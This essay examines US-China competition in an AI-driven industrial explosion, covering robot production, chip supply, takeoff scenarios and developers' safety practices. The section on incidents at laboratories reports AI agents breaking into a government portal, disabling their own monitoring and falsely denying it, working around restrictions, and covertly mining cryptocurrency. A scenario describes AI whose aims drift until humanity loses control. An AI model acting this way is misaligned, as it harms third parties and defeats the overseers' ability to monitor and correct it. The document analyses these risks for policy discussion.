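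*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of each. If robots did all the work and nearly all output went into new capacity, production would double about once a year. Including construction time, it would still double in well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

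Reinvestment is the main reason for the speed. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Robots would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder assumed American production methods from 2017 and no new technology, which makes the estimate cautious, but also assumed that AI can already do the physical work.

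Growth would start much more slowly, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. Current output of reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any.

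If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, they think factories could certainly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so production could exceed these figures in an intelligence explosion.

AI might direct human workers before it relies on robots, a phase that the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* A country with many experienced factory workers and suppliers would have an advantage in that phase, even if it had few advanced robots.

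### How much of a head start would the United States need?

China has far more factories than any other country. It produces about 29 per cent of the world's manufacturing output by value, compared with about 17 per cent for the United States, according to the World Bank. The gap in new robots is wider. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 354,000 new industrial robots in China in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total. The United States installed almost 38,500 and Germany fewer than 25,000. Germany accounted for 41 per cent of the EU's installations, so the EU installed about 60,000, more than the United States. But Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that the EU's total fell by 11 per cent in 2025 while China's rose by 20 per cent.

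China already had about 2 million robots at work, roughly 4.5 times as many as second-placed Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Chinese brands supply 55 per cent of the robots that Chinese factories buy, so export controls would damage this industry less than they have damaged AI chips.

An American lead in AI could make up for some of this. Suppose that an industrial explosion begins in each country when its AI becomes good enough, and that output then doubles at the same rate in both. The United States would have to start early enough to grow to China's size before China's own growth began:

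head start needed = doubling time × log₂(China's output / American output)

The table applies this to three measures of industrial strength. Its last two columns use the doubling times that Binder's estimates suggest, with and without delays.

| Measure | China's advantage | Head start if output doubles every year | Head start if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output | 1.7 to 1 | 9 months | 18 months |
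| Electricity generation | about 2 to 1 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 9 to 1 | 38 months | 76 months |

China's released models are probably four to eight months behind American ones. Even on the measure that favours China least, a lead of that size would not quite be enough to put American industry ahead of China's, so the United States could reach an intelligence explosion first and still end up with less industry.

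The robot figures probably exaggerate China's advantage. Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, but an industrial explosion would need millions of robots that can adapt to new tasks. Total manufacturing output is a better guide to how many adaptable robots a country could build. The calculation also assumes equal growth, but a country with more chips could use more AI engineers to design better machines.

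On the other hand, China builds factories faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. American companies could save some time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

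### A scenario with two endings

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025) shows how the speed of an intelligence explosion could determine which country's strengths matter. Romeo Dean, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote the scenario over three Sundays and warns that it is not well researched. In it, China is about five times ahead of the United States in energy, talent and robots at the end of the 2020s, and about five times behind in capital and compute. By 2032 each country has spent $400 billion on robots. Chinese robots cost about $2,000 each and American ones about $10,000, so China has 200 million and the United States 40 million.

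In January 2033 an American company fully automates its programming, and the story splits into two versions. In the fast version, the company's AI soon discovers a way of learning that needs about a thousandth of the data. The company already has the chips it needs, equivalent to 400 million H100s, but it delays training the new system for two months while its researchers work out how to make the AI love humans. By the end of the summer the system is far beyond human intelligence. It is fond of people at first, but its aims drift, and humanity permanently loses control. China's robots make no difference because they have no time to build anything.

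In the slow version, the important discovery is AI that learns on the job, so progress depends on how widely a country uses its AI. China uses its robots to build chip factories. By early 2034, an H100's worth of compute costs a Chinese company $500 and an American one $2,500. American companies spend two to three times as much on chips, but China still gets about twice as much compute in total.

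The two countries sabotage each other's projects, and China blockades Taiwan. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, four months ahead of the United States. The Chinese system then takes charge of nearly a billion robots and doubles their number every month. It also builds defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

China keeps control of its AI in this ending, but Dean does not think Chinese developers are more likely to do so than American ones. A fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more chips, but leaves little time to make the AI safe. A slow takeoff gives China time to use its factories and gives whoever is ahead more time for safety work. The same American company might have kept control if its takeoff had lasted two years.

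Parts of the slow version look too fast. Doubling the number of robots every month is twelve times as fast as Binder's estimate and would require a lot of new technology. The scenario also has China mass-producing chips with its own EUV machines in 2031. After talking to experts, Dean lowered his estimate of the chance of progress that fast from 50 per cent to about 30.

### Why a later explosion would favour China

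If an intelligence explosion came in 2027 or 2028, China would have to rely on roughly the chips it has now. By the mid-2030s, it might make enough of its own. Dean estimates that China was about 15 years behind ASML in chipmaking machines in 2023, but that it could repeat ASML's progress twice as fast because it can take apart existing machines, hire people who know how they work, and skip approaches that failed.

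American policy would also matter more if an intelligence explosion came later. The AI Futures Project thought that enforcing the chip controls properly could determine whether the United States has a slight lead that almost disappears by 2030 or a strong one that lasts until 2035 or beyond.

China's industrial lead won't necessarily grow if an intelligence explosion comes later. According to Popa, the International Federation of Robotics expects Chinese demand for factory robots to rise by only 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, much more slowly than in 2025. A delay would benefit China mainly by letting it catch up in chips while keeping its lead in factories.

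China's advantage in electricity may matter less than it seems. A reader of Dean's scenario pointed out that power is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 and needs one kilowatt. In Texas, five kilowatts of solar panels would produce that much on average and cost about $500, and batteries for the night would cost about $3,600. The total is about a fifth of the chip's price. Panels and batteries are also sold worldwide, so China could not easily use its large output of them to hold back other countries.

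That estimate is low because it leaves out land, installation, cooling and long cloudy periods, but even twice the cost would not stop a company that could afford the chips. Another reader agreed with the arithmetic but replied that the real problem in America was getting permission to build. The objection also depends on chips staying expensive. If a chip cost $2,500, as it does for American companies in the slow version of Dean's scenario, the panels and batteries would cost more than the chip, unless chips also needed much less power by then. Cheap electricity is therefore a small advantage in the 2020s but could become a large one once chips are plentiful. It would matter for factories too, since Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at the start of an industrial explosion.

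### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that Chinese AI companies are less careful about safety than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's testing centre, CAISI, used a common method of getting round safeguards, one of DeepSeek's R1 models obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. An independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused dangerous requests much less often than leading American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone who downloads them remove the safeguards.

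Anthropic competes with these companies, and it took all these findings from other organisations. Still, a gap as large as 94 to 8 is hard to explain by bias in choosing the test. By comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish long reports on their tests of new models, along with frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for and the precautions each would require.

American companies vary widely, though. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and didn't publish one until the following month. Chinese practice has improved. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests. The same month, the Chinese government issued a new version of its AI safety framework that discusses the danger of people losing control of AI.

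Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence of a Chinese company giving up some performance for safety. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model protects for longer than training the model to refuse, because users can easily undo the refusals but would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. But the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. Most of the model's hacking ability probably comes from its general programming skill, which no company would want to remove.

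European developers are hard to generalize about because there are so few. Google DeepMind's London researchers follow the same published framework as their American colleagues. In 2025, the French company Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on meeting developers' duties under the AI Act, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

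Signing does not make a company's models safe, however. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools, reported that two of Mistral's models were 18 to 40 times as likely as leading American ones to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, as Chinese companies do.

### Accidents at American laboratories

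The most serious known AI incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). In June one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

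Anthropic reported a similar problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

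The public knows about these cases largely because the companies looked for them and published what they found. American models are also more capable, so they have more opportunities to cause trouble. The cases therefore don't show that American developers are more careless. Chinese developers publish fewer such reports, which could mean that they have fewer accidents, notice fewer or keep quiet about them. They do publish some, however. Around the end of 2025, researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency during training and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, without being told to do either.

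The incidents are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the tests of malicious requests. Those tests check whether a model refuses to help a dangerous customer, such as a terrorist. During an intelligence explosion, the main danger would come from AI systems doing research inside the company, which might not follow their developers' instructions when nobody is checking. No published comparison shows whether Chinese or American companies are better at preventing this, but the American incidents show that the leading companies have not solved the problem.

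A shortage of chips could even make an intelligence explosion in China easier to supervise. By Gan's formula, China's smaller stock of chips would add about a year to an 18-month takeoff. Researchers would have more time to study each generation of models before the next one arrived, but a country trying to catch up might not use the time that way.

### Anthropic's argument about political systems

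Anthropic's paper, which is mainly about power, argues that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and that democracies should therefore stay ahead. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could replace them. China's government already uses facial recognition and other surveillance to control the population of Xinjiang, and better AI would make this cheaper and more thorough.

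The first country to develop a powerful model would also be the first to use it. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American power stations and communications networks before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities.

In one of the paper's two possible versions of 2028, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, prevented Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so their 2028 capabilities are not available in China until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the rules, and the United States has enough influence to negotiate with China about safety.

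In the other scenario, the United States has left these loopholes open or sold China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China uses them more widely in its economy and armed forces. China's cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries. The close race also makes companies in both countries less willing to delay a release for safety tests.

Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends because they would weaken its Chinese competitors. The American rules of November 2026 already cover much of what it asked for. The two scenarios compare a large American lead with a small one, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if China had a clear lead. That lead might reduce racing, but it would give the Chinese government the first access that Anthropic fears.

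### Would the government be in control?

The argument about political systems assumes that the builders can control what they build. An AI that ignored its developers would not enforce a country's values just because it was built there. The AI Futures Project recommends strict chip controls to people who care about America's rivalry with China, but it says it worries most about AI with the wrong goals, and it would prefer the two countries to stop racing.

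A simple example shows how the two concerns trade off. Suppose that the future is worth 100 if a democracy builds AI that it can control, 50 if an authoritarian government does, and nothing if nobody can control it. A democracy that proceeds carefully has a 60 per cent chance of arriving first, and whoever arrives first has a 60 per cent chance of staying in control. The average result is

0.6 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50) = 48

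If hurrying raised the democracy's chance of arriving first to 80 per cent but lowered the chance of control to 50 per cent, the result would be 0.5 × 90, or 45, so hurrying would be worse even though the better government would be more likely to win. With the same numbers, hurrying would be worthwhile if the chance of control stayed at or above about 53 per cent. People therefore have good reason to care which country builds AI first if they think it will be easy to control, but they should care more about how carefully anyone builds it if they expect control to be difficult.

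*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that controlling superintelligence is not the only problem. If developers make it obedient, whoever gives it orders could take over a country or the world, so the owner's character would matter more than if developers had failed to control it.

### Could American institutions abuse it?

The mechanism that Anthropic fears in China would also work in the United States. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, and democracies depend on those same people to refuse when a president or general breaks the law. Forethought imagines a small group that seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Binder argues that citizens have had some hold over their rulers because governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. An automated economy could fund the government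 and supply its army without them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position.

American courts, elections and newspapers would still make abuse harder than in China, but they are slow. After September 2001 the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. A leak exposed the programme in 2013, and Congress voted to end it in 2015. The Chinese system probably would not have corrected the abuse, but the American system took almost 14 years to do so. An 18-month takeoff would be over long before a similar correction.

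*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across several democracies, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Then an abusive American government would not control everything it needed. This conflicts with the idea that the safest course is for one democratic country to get as far ahead as possible.

### Owners and nations

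In the fast version of Dean's scenario, the company decides how quickly to proceed, and the American government knows little about it. Who runs the company then matters more than where it has its headquarters. Ownership could also decide who becomes rich. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes workers in Germany using instructions from American AI to build better robots with German machines. If one American company had a monopoly on the best AI, it could charge so much that most of the profit went to its shareholders, but if several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of it.

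Forethought thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as buildings and machines. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of it. If that capital could double every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, before competitors had caught up. At Binder's rate of about one doubling a year, the same growth would take nine years, and competitors and governments would have plenty of time to respond.

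A government could still exert power over a company that owned the AI by seizing its data centres, drafting its staff or forbidding it to sell abroad. In China, companies are already less separate from the state because the Communist Party can impose its wishes on any of them. In the United States, government control would depend on whether the government understood what a company had built soon enough to act.

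### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A country that led in AI might dominate the world without conquering anyone, by growing until every other economy was tiny by comparison. Rapid growth alone would not do this, because if two economies both double every year, the ratio between them stays the same. A country can outgrow the others only if larger economies grow faster, or if it has a long head start. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives four times the production.

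Forethought's argument depends on the first possibility. If output makes more AI and robots, and those also improve the technology, the growth rate could rise with the size of the economy. Its simplest model for output Y after t years is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. The table starts with one country at 60 per cent of the world economy and chooses k so that its output doubles in the first year.

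| Years | Leading country's output | Rest of the world's output | Leading country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 1.9 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The formula reaches infinity after two years, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. The share might still become very large first.

To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country must start with more than half of world output. Otherwise the other countries could trade with each other, form a larger economy and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach about 73 per cent. China might also pass half if superintelligence required a lot of new industry. The United States and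 its allies together already produce more than half.

The leader must also accept a temporary loss. No country can make advanced chips alone, so suddenly ending trade would be very expensive. Forethought suggests that a leader could separate its economy gradually, or threaten to separate in order to get trade terms that preserved its lead. If the economy were doubling every few months, a short setback might seem minor.

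The hardest requirement is to stop other countries from copying. Foreign engineers can take apart any robot sold abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by using their AI abroad, and the new factories would then be there too. To prevent copying, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, including sales to other democracies. Forethought thinks the government might do so only if a small group had taken over the country, or if the United States and its allies acted together to shut out authoritarian states. A group led by China could likewise shut out the United States and its allies.

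In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI did all the research, because rivals would have no human researchers to bribe or hire. The reader thought even a small country could then outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is convincing for research secrets, but it does not apply to exported machines, and a small country would depend on trade more than the United States or China would.

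Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have resources nobody on Earth could match. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of the world economy could take much more than 60 per cent of the resources in space.

The essay deliberately leaves out war, and other countries might well attack before they became irrelevant. One of Dean's readers doubted that even a much larger economy could protect a country from every weapon. A missile shield does not stop a nuclear bomb in a shipping container or an engineered disease. In 1994 the United States was far stronger than North Korea but did not attack its nuclear facilities, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. North Korea later built nuclear weapons. A country that fell behind in an industrial explosion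 might use a similar threat to gain time for its own AI to catch up.
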